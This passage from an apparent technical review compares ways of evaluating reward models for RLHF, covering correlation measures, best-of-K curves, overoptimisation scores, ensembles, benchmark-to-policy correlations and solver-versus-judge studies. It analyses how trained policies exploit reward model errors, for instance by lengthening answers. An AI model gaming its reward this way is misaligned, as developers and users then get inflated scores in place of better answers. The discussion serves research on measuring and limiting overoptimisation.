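A tester can also measure the distance between two reward functions without using pairs. The first step is to subtract each function's average score for a prompt from its scores for that prompt, which removes the arbitrary constant. The tester then calculates the correlation between the two sets of scores, which ignores their overall scale.

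A measure based on the correlation between scores and true quality gives large errors more weight than ranking accuracy does. Suppose the true quality of ordinary answers has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model scores these answers exactly right. Suppose it also gives a score of +3 to bad answers whose true quality is −3. If 1 percent of answers are bad, ranking accuracy is 98 percent but the correlation is 0.83, which should worry a tester more. If 1 in 10,000 are bad, the correlation is 0.998. A measure averaged over a fixed set of answers therefore still misses faults that are rare in that set, however common they become in training.

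### Best-of-K curves on code

A tester can look at the answers the reward model selects, as PPE's best-of-K measure does, instead of averaging over a fixed set. Frick and colleagues point out that a larger K makes it more likely that at least one answer is correct, but also more likely that one scores too high because of a fault in the reward model.

On the coding problems, many of the reward models overoptimised. Ranking accuracy explains part of this. Let p be the share of a language model's answers that are correct, and a the reward model's accuracy on pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer. Then

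chance that best-of-2 is correct = p² + 2p(1 − p) · a

With p at 0.5, this is higher than p only if a is above one half. InternLM2-7B-Reward ranked 44 percent of the coding pairs correctly, which would put best-of-2 at 47 percent, worse than taking an answer at random. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B ranked 74 percent correctly, which would give 62 percent. (These are rough figures, since both p and a vary from problem to problem.)

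If a reward model does worse than chance on pairs, ranking accuracy already reveals the fault. A curve that rises and then falls is more worrying, because pairwise accuracy can still be fairly high.

Frick and colleagues stopped at 32 answers partly because this gives a KL divergence (about 2.5 by the formula) similar to that of PPO training. But Gao and colleagues found that equal divergence doesn't mean equal optimisation when the methods differ, so a reward model that performs well at K = 32 might still fail in PPO.

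### Evaluating by degree of overoptimisation

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, turned Gao and colleagues' curves into a score for each reward model. They used mathematics, where a correct answer serves as the ground truth, and tested 14 public reward models instead of training proxies on a gold model. For each of 500 problems, they drew 1,024 solutions from a policy and had the reward model choose among them. They fitted one curve, f, to the true reward of the chosen solutions and another, g, to the proxy reward. The degree of overoptimisation is the area between the curves divided by the area under the true one:

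γ = ∫₀ᵏ |f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫₀ᵏ f(x) dx

where x is the distance √KL and k is the largest distance in the experiment. If the proxy tracks the truth perfectly, γ is 0. If f is the curve from the earlier table, x(1 − 0.25x), and g is x(1 − 0.1x), then γ is about 0.41 for up to 1,024 solutions.

The name is slightly misleading because γ measures the gap between the two curves, not the fall in quality. If f(x) = x and g(x) = 2x, γ is 1 even though the true reward never falls. γ also depends on putting both rewards on a common scale.

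Kim and colleagues found that γ was closely related to the results of best-of-64 sampling. This is hardly surprising when both are measured on the same 500 problems, since both depend on whether the reward model picks correct solutions from the same policy. The relationship also held on 390 problems from Chinese college entrance exams, and for policies trained with PPO, where γ accounted for more than 70 percent of the variation in results (r² above 0.7). These two findings are better evidence, although the PPO experiments covered only nine or ten reward models for each policy.

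Calculating γ takes more than 500,000 solutions per reward model, so the researchers looked for a test that would predict γ from fewer solutions. They tried 16 designs, varying where the correct and incorrect solutions came from and how many the reward model had to compare. The table gives r² between test scores and γ for seven of them, with two policies.

| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | What counts | MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
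|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | GPT-4 without RLHF | One pair | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | GPT-4 without RLHF | One pair | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from varied models | One pair | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, three styles | GPT-4o, three styles | Average of nine pairs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from varied models | Beating all nine | 0.94 | 0.80 |
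| Three, from varied models | Three, from varied models | Average of nine pairs | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Three, from varied models | Three, from varied models | All correct above all incorrect | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The first row is the design of RewardBench's mathematics items, and its scores give almost no information about γ. The human solutions average 219 tokens, compared with 407 for step-by-step solutions from language models, so a reward model could tell right from wrong by length. Rewriting the human solutions helped only a little, much less than taking the incorrect solutions from many models.

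The fourth row follows RM-Bench in using three styles of one solution. These varied less than solutions from different models, and the test predicted γ less well. RM-Bench is still useful for detecting style bias in a reward model, but that is a narrower question than how the reward model will behave when selecting from a thousand solutions.

Kim and colleagues warn against choosing a test only because it predicts γ. One design had an r² near 0.9 for γ but only 0.74 for PPO results, while another reached 0.83 for PPO. They see this as Goodhart's law applied to benchmarks. The warning is sensible, but with so few reward models, the difference between 0.74 and 0.83 could easily be due to chance. A simpler explanation, which they also mention, is that strict tests that require every correct solution to win resemble best-of-N more than PPO, because PPO learns from all the scores and not just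 the highest.

The researchers then tried the three-against-three design on code and safety with nine reward models and best-of-16 sampling. It predicted results on code better than RewardBench or RM-Bench. Its r² on safety was not statistically significant, although its rank correlation was above 0.6. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the safety test and judged the selected answers, so part of that correlation may come from using the same judge twice.

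### What safeguards imply for testing

Developers usually restrain optimisation against a reward model, and they have several ways to limit the damage from its errors. If these work well enough, the errors that are most serious in theory may rarely cause problems in practice.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given distance. It only made training settle at a shorter distance, much as early stopping would. They caution that this result may depend on their settings. If it holds, the penalty doesn't make a poor reward model better to train against, and the developer still has to know how far the model can move from its starting point before further training makes it worse.

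*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) used early stopping in PPO training, evaluating checkpoints every 200 steps and keeping the one with the best reward score on validation prompts. This guards against overoptimisation only if the score comes from something other than the reward model used in training. The training reward model's score usually keeps rising after quality has begun to fall, so choosing the checkpoint with the highest such score would tend to select the most overoptimised one.

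An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) is an early example of using one to lower the reward for answers on which the models disagree. Suppose four reward models each inflate the scores of 1 percent of answers, and the lowest of the four scores is used as the reward. If their errors are independent, all four inflate the score of only one answer in 100 million, but if they share the same fault, it is still one in 100. Reward models built on the same base model or the same preference data often share faults, so testing each one separately won't show how well the ensemble works. The tester also needs to know whether the models fail on the same answers.

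Developers can also collect new comparisons during training and refresh the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds with a new reward model in each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d + β · log k)

which is higher than without refreshing by β · d · log k. The gain can't continue for ever as k grows, and Gao and colleagues didn't test the formula with repeated rounds.

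Fully retraining the reward model in every round is expensive. In their work on real-time aligned reward models, Huang and colleagues instead update a small part of it after each training step, using the policy's internal activations as extra input. Adding this to a standard training algorithm raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark with an LLM judge, by 5.2 to 8.0 percent, or by 2.9 to 6.1 percent after correcting for length. The method needs no new human labels because it treats the reward model's own highest-scoring answer as "chosen" and its lowest-scoring one as "rejected". But if the top answer has an inflated score, the update reinforces the mistake.

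These safeguards weaken the case against ordinary accuracy tests without removing it. A low average error limits the loss for a developer who draws 16 answers and keeps the best one, but not for someone who trains for thousands of steps with a small KL penalty. A test result would be more useful if it included how far answers can be optimised against the reward model before they stop improving, which best-of-K curves show.

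*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* found that, with a fixed labeling budget, adding answers to each prompt was more effective than adding prompts. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's results in its weakest categories tended to predict the trained policy's performance better than its average result did. They think this is because a policy can exploit any weakness.

The selection example suggests a check that takes even less work. Scoring answers with a reward model takes little compute and no labels, so a tester could score 10,000 answers and ask people to read only the ten highest-scoring. If 1 percent of answers are bad but outscore the rest, all ten will almost certainly be bad, whereas accuracy on 1,000 random pairs would be 98 percent. Even if only 1 in 10,000 is bad, the top answer has a 63 percent chance of being one of them. But the check can only find faults in answers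 that the policy already gives. Training makes other answers common, so the tester would have to repeat the check with new answers as the policy changes.

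## How well benchmark scores predict the trained model

The most direct test would be to train a policy with every candidate reward model, but that takes a lot of compute. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 reward models on four small policies. With three runs for each combination, this required 156 training runs, each on two or four high-end GPUs.

The result can also be hard to interpret. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* points out that a bad policy doesn't show whether the reward model or the training was at fault. The algorithm, its settings, the starting policy and chance all affect the outcome. In experiments by Shang and colleagues, internlm2-1_8b-reward produced the largest improvement of the 13 reward models when training started from OLMo-2-1B-SFT. Starting from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the same reward model made the policy much worse,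 and an LLM judge preferred the trained policy's answers to the original's in under 1 percent of cases. The researchers repeated the Llama experiment three times on a second set of prompts. Quality changed by −0.69 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.92, so results varied widely even with the same reward model and starting policy.

A benchmark avoids these costs if its scores predict what training would produce. To test this, researchers train a policy with each of several reward models and calculate the correlation between the benchmark scores and the policies' performance. Some report Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the two sets of numbers follow a straight line. Others report Spearman correlation, which compares only the rankings.

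### Nine policies and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues carried out the best-known test of this kind for PPE. They sampled 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and had nine reward models score all 128,000 answers. For each reward model, they labelled the highest-scoring answer to each prompt "chosen" and an answer from a randomly drawn rank "rejected". They then trained nine copies of the Llama model with DPO, one on each reward model's pairs. Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing the trained copies with one another and with three unaltered Llama models.

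The policy trained with Athene-RM-70B had the highest Arena score of the nine, 1216, compared with 1178 for the model they all started from. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by far the largest reward model, produced the lowest-scoring policy, at 1172. On Arena's scale, a 44-point lead means voters prefer the top policy to the bottom one about 56 percent of the time. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the starting model, but by less than the margin of error of about 10 points either way. InternLM2-7B-Reward produced the third-best policy, even though it had ranked only 44 percent of PPE's coding pairs correctly.

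Ranking accuracy on human votes predicted these results best. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for their benchmark, rising to 0.80 when they counted mainly a reward model's weakest categories. The correctness problems predicted the results less well, and mathematics was the most useful of the five subjects. How well a reward model ranked the 20 chatbots barely correlated with the quality of the policy it trained. The researchers suggest that this measure is too coarse, because training depends on individual comparisons. The reward models may also have varied too little on this measure for a relationship to show, since even the one that came last on single votes ranked the chatbots almost as well as the best judges did.

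RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena results, but the researchers had picked the nine reward models partly because they did well on RewardBench. Among reward models with similarly high scores, small differences may reflect fitting to the benchmark or chance. The experiment therefore doesn't show that RewardBench would fail to separate a good reward model from a bad one.

### How little nine reward models can establish

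Thousands of votes make each policy's Arena score fairly precise, but the correlation rests on only nine reward models. To calculate its margin of error, statisticians convert the correlation r to

z = ½ · ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n reward models. A correlation of 0.77 gives a z of 1.02, and nine reward models give a standard error of 0.41. The 95 percent interval for z therefore runs from 0.22 to 1.82. Converted back, the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.22 to 0.95. With 50 reward models, the interval would be about 0.63 to 0.86.

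Even this is optimistic, because the researchers compared many measures and then emphasised those that worked. PPE's analysis covers five measures on five correctness benchmarks and seven measures on seven categories of human votes, for a total of 74 correlations. A measure unrelated to the results would reach a correlation of 0.77 by chance about 0.8 percent of the time. If all 74 correlations were due to chance and independent of one another, at least one would reach 0.77 about 43 percent of the time. The measures overlap heavily, so the actual probability is lower, but the difference between 0.77 and 0.80 is not meaningful.

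Calculated from the published scores, the correlation between average accuracy on the correctness problems and the Arena score is about 0.60, but it falls to about 0.33 without Athene-RM-70B, which came first on both. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited them to nine reward models, and that their result applies to one starting policy and one algorithm.

### Best-of-N and PPO compared

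*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* avoided the cost of human voters by using reward models as the truth, as Gao and colleagues had done. The researchers trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same preference data, but swapped the labels on a different share of the pairs for each. Each of the ten in turn served as the gold model and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. They measured the outcome as the share of the possible improvement that a policy achieved:

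share of possible gain = (R(π) − R(π₀)) / (R(π*) − R(π₀))

Here R is the average gold score, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy optimised against the proxy, and π* is the policy optimised in the same way against the gold model.

Accuracy on RewardBench's items had a Spearman correlation with this outcome of 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. The researchers also took the most accurate proxy for each gold model, ranked its policy among the nine, and averaged one divided by the rank, which gave 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO. Always choosing the second-best proxy would give 0.50, and choosing at random would give 0.31 on average. Choosing by accuracy was therefore much better than choosing at random, but it often missed the best proxy.

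These conditions should have favoured accuracy as a predictor. All ten reward models shared a base model and differed mainly in how much random noise their labels contained, whereas reward models from different developers can have different systematic faults.

The researchers then varied the test items. Taking the answers from the policy itself raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO but lowered it from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N. The prompts mattered more for PPO, where the correlation weakened steadily as GPT-4o reworded a larger share of them. Accuracy on mathematics items had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results in mathematics, but only 0.15 with PPO results in the same subject. The researchers suggest this is because PPO trains on all the prompts together, so what the policy learns from one kind affects how it handles the others.

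Malik and colleagues found a larger difference between the two methods when they tested RewardBench 2. For best-of-N, they drew 16 answers per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an openly released model trained only to imitate sample answers. They had 113 reward models choose among these answers on seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, reasoning, chat and instruction following. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with their average result on these tests. The interval is narrow, about 0.82 to 0.91, because there were so many reward models, although those that share training data and base models aren't really independent. Scores in the factuality domain predicted the average best, and scores in the mathematics domain predicted mathematics and coding results especially well.

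They then trained the same starting policy by PPO with 17 of the reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a version trained by DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. Reward models with low RewardBench 2 scores tended to produce worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies about as good as the DPO version.

Some of the flatness may come from how the researchers chose which results to report. They tried several settings for each reward model and reported the best checkpoint. A policy that improved and then deteriorated would therefore look as good as one that kept its gains, even though a reward model that allows such a decline is riskier to use.

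Some high-scoring reward models did much worse than this. The policy often failed to improve when the reward model was built on a different model from the policy, such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the Tulu policy. Both come from the same pretrained Llama model, so a difference in later training was apparently enough to cause the failure. Results were also worse when the reward model was trained only on Skywork's preference data, whose prompts differed from those in the PPO run. The problem remained when Malik and colleagues weakened the KL penalty, and other benchmarks predicted it no better.

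### Thirteen reward models on four policies

The 156 runs by Shang and colleagues show how much the policy affects how well benchmark scores predict the trained model. The runs used RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer's score with the average score of other answers to the same prompt. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the ground truth by labelling the items used to measure accuracy and scoring the policies before and after training.

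The researchers suspected that ordinary accuracy counts too many harmless mistakes. Training makes an answer less likely if it scores below the policy's average, so ranking two such answers in the wrong order should do little damage. They therefore defined a harm-aware accuracy, which counts an item as correct if

max r(x, rejected) < max{r(x, chosen), V}

where V is the reward model's average score for answers that the starting policy gives to that prompt. Suppose V is 1.0 and the chosen answer scores 0.2. A rejected answer that scores 0.6 is an error under ordinary accuracy but not under this one. If it scored 1.4, both would count the error, because training would then make the bad answer more common.

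The table gives Spearman correlations, derived from the published results, between reward model accuracy and the improvement in ground truth reward. The first two columns are for accuracy on prompts from the policy's training set, and the last is for accuracy on RewardBench 2 items, relabelled by ArmoRM.

| Starting policy | Ordinary accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy | Ordinary accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
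|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | −0.24 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 | −0.89 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

A developer who picked a reward model by harm-aware accuracy would have chosen the best of the 13 for both Llama policies, but the third-worst for OLMo. Picking by ordinary accuracy would have meant using Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B for every policy and losing between 3 and 26 percent of the best available improvement. That reward model improved Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by 0.278, almost exactly the average of all 13. Another reward model, internlm2-1_8b-reward, made two of the four policies much worse, even though its ordinary accuracy of 82.8 percent was in the middle of the 13.

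In the OLMo results on RewardBench 2, the two reward models with the lowest accuracy produced the two best policies. Shang and colleagues attribute the poor predictions on these items to the difference between the benchmark's prompts and the training prompts, which fits the rewording results in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. But the improvements for OLMo ranged only from 0.21 to 0.28, so a strong rank correlation corresponds to small differences in quality. The margin of error is also wide with only thirteen reward models. A correlation of 0.40 has a confidence interval from about −0.19 to 0.78, which includes both zero and the 0.77 from PPE.

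These experiments give little support to the idea that a reward model should always be built on the same model as the policy. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the four reward models built on Qwen3 produced improvements of 2.20 to 2.21, while one built on Llama 3.2 produced the largest, 2.26. Frick and colleagues likewise got their third-best Llama policy from an InternLM reward model. The sharp drop that Malik and colleagues observed may depend on their algorithm or choice of models, so developers would do better to test for it in their own setup than to assume that it will or won't occur.

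### Personalised and newer tests

Ma and colleagues tested whether Personalized RewardBench predicts how well a policy meets individual users' wishes. They used six scalar reward models, a very small policy (Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct), and an LLM judge that was given each user's list of wishes. The Spearman correlation between benchmark scores and the policy's results was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. They present this as strong predictive power because two older personalised benchmarks predicted less well. But with only six reward models, a random ranking would reach at least 0.26 about a third of the time and at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time.

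They also report an NDCG of about 0.92, a measure that gives more weight to getting the top of the ranking right. Random rankings of six reward models average about 0.70. One in six random rankings puts the best reward model first, and any ranking that does so scores at least 0.90. The researchers defend the small sample by noting that they measured each reward model's accuracy on roughly a thousand pairs per subject. That makes the accuracies precise, but the correlation is still limited by having only six reward models.

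On a scale from 0 to 1, the policy's answers averaged 0.14 before any optimisation. Best-of-16 sampling raised the average with all six reward models, to between 0.18 and 0.23. PPO without a KL penalty gave averages from 0.08 to 0.33, and two of the six reward models left the policy worse than it was before training. The reward model with the lowest benchmark accuracy, internlm2-1_8b-reward, came second in both tests. The same model had earlier worked best for OLMo and ruined a Llama policy.

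*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) introduces a benchmark called CARE and reports a closer link between benchmark scores and training results. The researchers trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models, using the GRPO algorithm. CARE scores accounted for more than 60 percent of the variation in the trained policies' results, while scores on M-RewardBench, a multilingual test, accounted for less than 10 percent. This suggests that a benchmark can predict training results when it measures what the developer wants from the policy. However, CARE, PPE and Personalized RewardBench each outperformed older benchmarks in experiments set up by their own designers, so independent replications would be more convincing.

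*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that RewardBench scores were useful overall for choosing a reward model, but a higher score didn't always lead to better results on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark. A reward model with 7 billion parameters raised the policy's scores mainly by making its answers longer. One with 72 billion kept answer length stable and produced the best ArenaHard results after a correction for style. It also led to about 3 percent higher accuracy on a mathematics competition, while the choice of reward model changed coding results by less than 1 percent.

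Which reward model is better can also depend on when training stops. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared generative reward models with 4 billion parameters before and after training them as judges. When the judges reasoned before answering, the trained judge's policy was ahead at its peak, with a rating of 803 on the study's gold scale. By step 460 it had fallen to 501, below the 542 of the untrained judge's policy. When the judges gave only a verdict, the trained judge's policy stayed ahead throughout. In a separate experiment with successive checkpoints of one judge, the most accurate checkpoint didn't necessarily train the best policy.

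### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Use of the reward model | Reward models | Judge of the result | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Best-of-16 | 113 | Seven language model tests | 0.87 |
| Frick and colleagues | DPO | 9 | Human voters | 0.77 |
| *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* | Best-of-N | 10 | Another reward model | 0.75 |
| *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* | PPO | 10 | Another reward model | 0.61 |
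| Ma and colleagues | PPO | 6 | LLM judge | 0.37 |
| Ma and colleagues | Best-of-16 | 6 | LLM judge | 0.26 |
| Shang and colleagues | RLOO | 13 | Another reward model | −0.21 to 0.34 |
| Malik and colleagues | PPO | 17 | Nine language model tests | Little gain above a score of about 50 |

Apart from the tiny personalised study, the high correlations come from experiments in which the reward model chose among existing answers, which is very close to what a benchmark measures. PPE belongs in this group even though it involved training, because the "chosen" answer in each pair was the best of 16 from the starting model. The policy never produced new answers for the reward model to score, so it couldn't learn to exploit the reward model's errors. In PPO and RLOO, the policy can learn to do this, and the outcome also depends on factors that accuracy doesn't measure, such as the training settings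 and the starting policy.

The range of reward models matters too. If two quantities have a correlation of r across a wide range, and a researcher keeps only cases whose spread on the first quantity is a fraction u of the original, the expected correlation becomes

r · u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

assuming that the relationship is linear and equally loose everywhere. With r at 0.87 and u at one quarter, this gives 0.40. A benchmark could therefore be very good at separating strong reward models from weak ones and still be of little help in choosing among the leaders. The 13 reward models in the RLOO experiments had accuracies between 78 and 86 percent on the training prompts. In *R-Align* (2026), generative reward models with accuracies between 73 and 76 percent showed a correlation of 0.37 with training results. A narrow range can't produce the strongly negative values for OLMo, though, so it doesn't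 explain everything.

The studies also define a good policy differently. Shang and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the ground truth instead of ArmoRM. From their published figures, the correlation between ordinary accuracy and improvement is about 0.76, compared with −0.11 in the original experiment. Five of the 13 reward models tested were smaller or Qwen-based models from the same family as the new ground-truth model, and they probably agreed with it on both the test items and the policies' answers. Among the other eight, the correlation is about 0.51, still far above the original. Much of accuracy's apparent failure to predict improvement may therefore come from the choice of ArmoRM.

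When Frick and colleagues corrected the Arena results for style, the human-vote half of PPE predicted them slightly less well, while the correctness half did as well as before. The human-vote half had partly been predicting which policies would write in a style that voters like.

### What a developer can infer from a score

For best-of-N sampling, a high benchmark score is good evidence that a reward model will select good responses, especially if the benchmark covers the relevant subject. The 0.87 correlation comes from testing many reward models on a realistic task, and developers can check their choice of reward model with little effort by running the leading candidates on a few hundred prompts.

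A high score is a reason to shortlist a reward model for RLHF training. In the PPO experiments on RewardBench 2, a reward model scoring 50 was about as useful as one scoring 68, so a lead of a few points shouldn't outweigh a better match with the policy and prompts. Malik and colleagues advise developers to train their own base model with the data and settings of a top-scoring reward model instead of downloading that reward model. They regard good accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for RLHF.

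A reward model with a low benchmark score can still train a good policy. RM-Gemma-2B ranked only 39 percent of the relabelled RewardBench 2 items correctly, compared with about 25 percent for guessing. This was the lowest score of the 13 reward models that Shang and colleagues used, yet RM-Gemma-2B trained the second-best policy from both Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo. Its accuracy on the training prompts was 78 percent, so its low benchmark score was partly due to unfamiliar prompts. Before rejecting a low-scoring reward model, a developer should therefore measure its accuracy on prompts from the planned training run.

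None of these scores can replace a trial run with the intended policy. The trial should include several checkpoints and more than one random seed, and something other than the training reward model should judge the results. Such a trial would have made the collapse with internlm2-1_8b-reward obvious, even though the model's 82.8 percent accuracy on the training prompts looked ordinary.

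## Why capability tests do not show whether a model judges well

Trial runs are expensive, but developers already publish capability scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge for every major language model. If models that solve problems well also score other models' answers well, a developer could choose a reward model by the capability scores of the language model it is built on and skip reward model benchmarks.

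A model might solve a problem and still fail to recognise a correct solution to it, because these are separate abilities. Giving scores that another model can safely train against is a third ability, which a model might lack even if it recognises correct solutions in a test.

### The case for relying on capability

A judge that can solve a problem only has to compare its own result with the answers in front of it. If a model solves a share s of problems and guesses between the two answers on the rest, it picks the correct one with probability

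s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2

If a model judges a pair of answers correctly whenever it can solve the problem and guesses otherwise, a model that solves 60 percent of problems should judge 80 percent of pairs correctly. A developer who knows the solve rate would then need no separate test of judgment.

*S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested generative reward models on PPE's questions both as solvers and as judges. When scores were averaged for each model, better solvers were better judges, and models that solved about equally well also judged about equally well. When the prompt included the correct answer, every model's judging accuracy rose to about 95 percent, so the models had misjudged mainly because they didn't know the answer.

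Scalar reward models also inherit ability from the models they are built on. Malik and colleagues trained 120 of them under controlled conditions. With the same preference data, the best one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 72.8 on RewardBench 2, and the best one built on the 70-billion-parameter version averaged 76.1. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct is strong at mathematics for its size, and the reward model built on it scored 71.6 in that domain, compared with 69.9 for the one built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama. A developer could have guessed from an ordinary mathematics benchmark that the Qwen-based reward model would do well in mathematics.

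Recent language models can also judge very well. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) tests whether LLM judges can follow the steps of an AI agent that operates a computer. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 97.0 on identifying which subgoal a step was meant to serve, compared with 98.4 for people. Larger models in the GPT-5.6 family generally judged better than smaller ones, although the improvement levelled off.

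### Problems a model can solve but not judge

Because averages don't show what happens on a single problem, Sun and colleagues counted how often a model misjudged a pair of answers to a problem it had solved. This happened on 14.9 to 35.2 percent of the solved problems, depending on the model. It would almost never happen if models made full use of their solving ability when they judged.

Some of those solutions were probably lucky guesses. On a test with four options, a model that knows 20 percent of the answers and guesses the rest scores 40 percent, so half of its correct answers are guesses. If it judges the problems it guessed correctly at chance, it misjudges 25 percent of the problems it solved, even if it makes no other errors. This may be why Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed most often, at 44.5 percent, on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. But on the MATH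 dataset, a model has to produce the answer itself, which leaves little room for luck, and Qwen still misjudged 33.7 percent of the problems it had solved.

The researchers attribute the gap to models solving problems less well when judging. They trained Qwen to write its own solution before its verdict and split the reward equally between the two. They report that this cut the gap by 16.2 percent, compared with 6.9 percent when they rewarded only the verdict.

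In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) also compared solving with judging on the same problems. They took difficult questions with known answers, had GPT-4o answer each one several times, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. This gave 350 pairs, including 56 in mathematics and 42 in coding. They showed each judge every pair in both orders and gave it no credit for a pair if its verdict changed with the order. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved and the percentage of pairs it judged correctly.

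| Model | Maths: solved | Maths: judged | Code: solved | Code: judged | All: solved | All: judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 59.5 | 54.6 | 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7 | 66.1 | 88.1 | 64.3 | 64.6 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 67.9 | 69.6 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.7 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 26.2 | 40.3 | 47.1 |

(The published figure for Llama solving the mathematics problems is 63.27 percent, which isn't a possible score on 56 problems. It fits the 98 reasoning problems, so the paper has probably swapped the two entries, and 67.9 is the right one.)

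The overall figures for judging and solving are close, and Tan and colleagues conclude that the two are highly correlated, but the results vary widely by subject. All four models judged mathematics better than they solved it, perhaps because finding an error is easier than finding a solution. In coding they all did worse as judges, by 14 to 38 points. A judge that solved 88 percent of the coding problems and guessed at random on the rest would get about 91 percent of the pairs right, since random guesses favour the correct answer in both orders a quarter of the time. Claude got 64 percent. Forty-two problems is a small sample, but a coding benchmark would not have revealed a shortfall this large.

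Models that reason at length before they answer did much better. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest setting, judged all 42 coding pairs correctly and 80.9 percent of the whole set. Tan and colleagues don't report how many of the problems it could solve, so its score doesn't show whether the gap between solving and judging had closed.

### Judging one answer at a time

A judge can also look at a single answer and say whether it is correct. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, tested 11 models this way on 21 tasks. They scored the judges by F1, which combines precision P (the share of the answers a judge called correct that really were) with recall R (the share of the correct answers that it called correct):

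F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

On MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, Llama 3.1 405B judged answers with an F1 of 0.89 on questions it could answer itself and 0.33 on questions it couldn't. This gap is not strong evidence that knowing the answer makes a model a good judge, because a judge that never read the answers could produce the same two figures. If the share of correct answers is a, a judge that calls every answer correct has a precision of a, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 2a/(1 + a). This F1 is 0.89 when a is 0.8 and 0.33 when a is 0.2. The share tends to be higher on questions the judge can answer, because questions that are easy for the judge tend to be easy for the model being judged too.

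The judges did lean this way. On MMLU-Pro they called answers correct 11 to 22 percentage points more often than the answers were. To remove the effect, Lin and colleagues calculated a partial correlation for individual questions:

r(G, J given A) = (r_GJ − r_GA · r_JA) / √[(1 − r_GA²)(1 − r_JA²)]

G records whether the judge can solve the question, J whether it judges the answer correctly, and A whether the answer is correct. Suppose the correlation is 0.25 between G and J, 0.4 between G and A, and 0.5 between J and A. The partial correlation between G and J, controlling for A, is then only 0.06. The researchers found that the link in real data was generally weak too.

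The link between solving ability and judging ability became stronger, by 0.35 on average, when each judge answered the question first and used its own answer as a reference. But a judge whose own answer is wrong will then tend to reject correct ones.

A model's accuracy as a judge also depends on its prompt. Frick and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 as a judge on PPE's mathematics pairs with two different prompts. It was right 86 percent of the time with the Arena-Hard prompt, which tells the judge to write its own answer first, and 63 percent of the time with a prompt from AlpacaEval. On coding pairs, it was close to chance with either prompt (54 and 52 percent). A mathematics benchmark would give Claude a single score, which couldn't distinguish between these two judges.

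Models may also find their own mistakes especially hard to detect. When Tan and colleagues rebuilt JudgeBench with answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3 to 44.8 percent. Other models' scores fell too, so the new pairs were harder in general, and the researchers had chosen questions that Claude answered inconsistently. Still, a judge built on the same model as the policy it trains is likely to share the policy's misconceptions.

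Much stronger models than o3-mini have appeared since, and the 2026 studies of them had mixed results. These studies mostly test judges on records of AI agents at work, where the results on computer use are close to human level. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) planted a fault in one of two otherwise matching records of a research agent and checked whether judges noticed. The best judges scored 45.7 percent on faults in reasoning, 54.5 percent on tool use and 47.5 percent on the quality of the final report. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) had people label 120 attempts at the tasks in tau2-bench, a customer service test. In ten cases, the annotators agreed that the agent had committed to an action too early. Two LLM judges passed all ten, while the benchmark's own scoring program failed all ten. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested as a stronger judge, was not significantly better than an automatic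 check at the moment of commitment.

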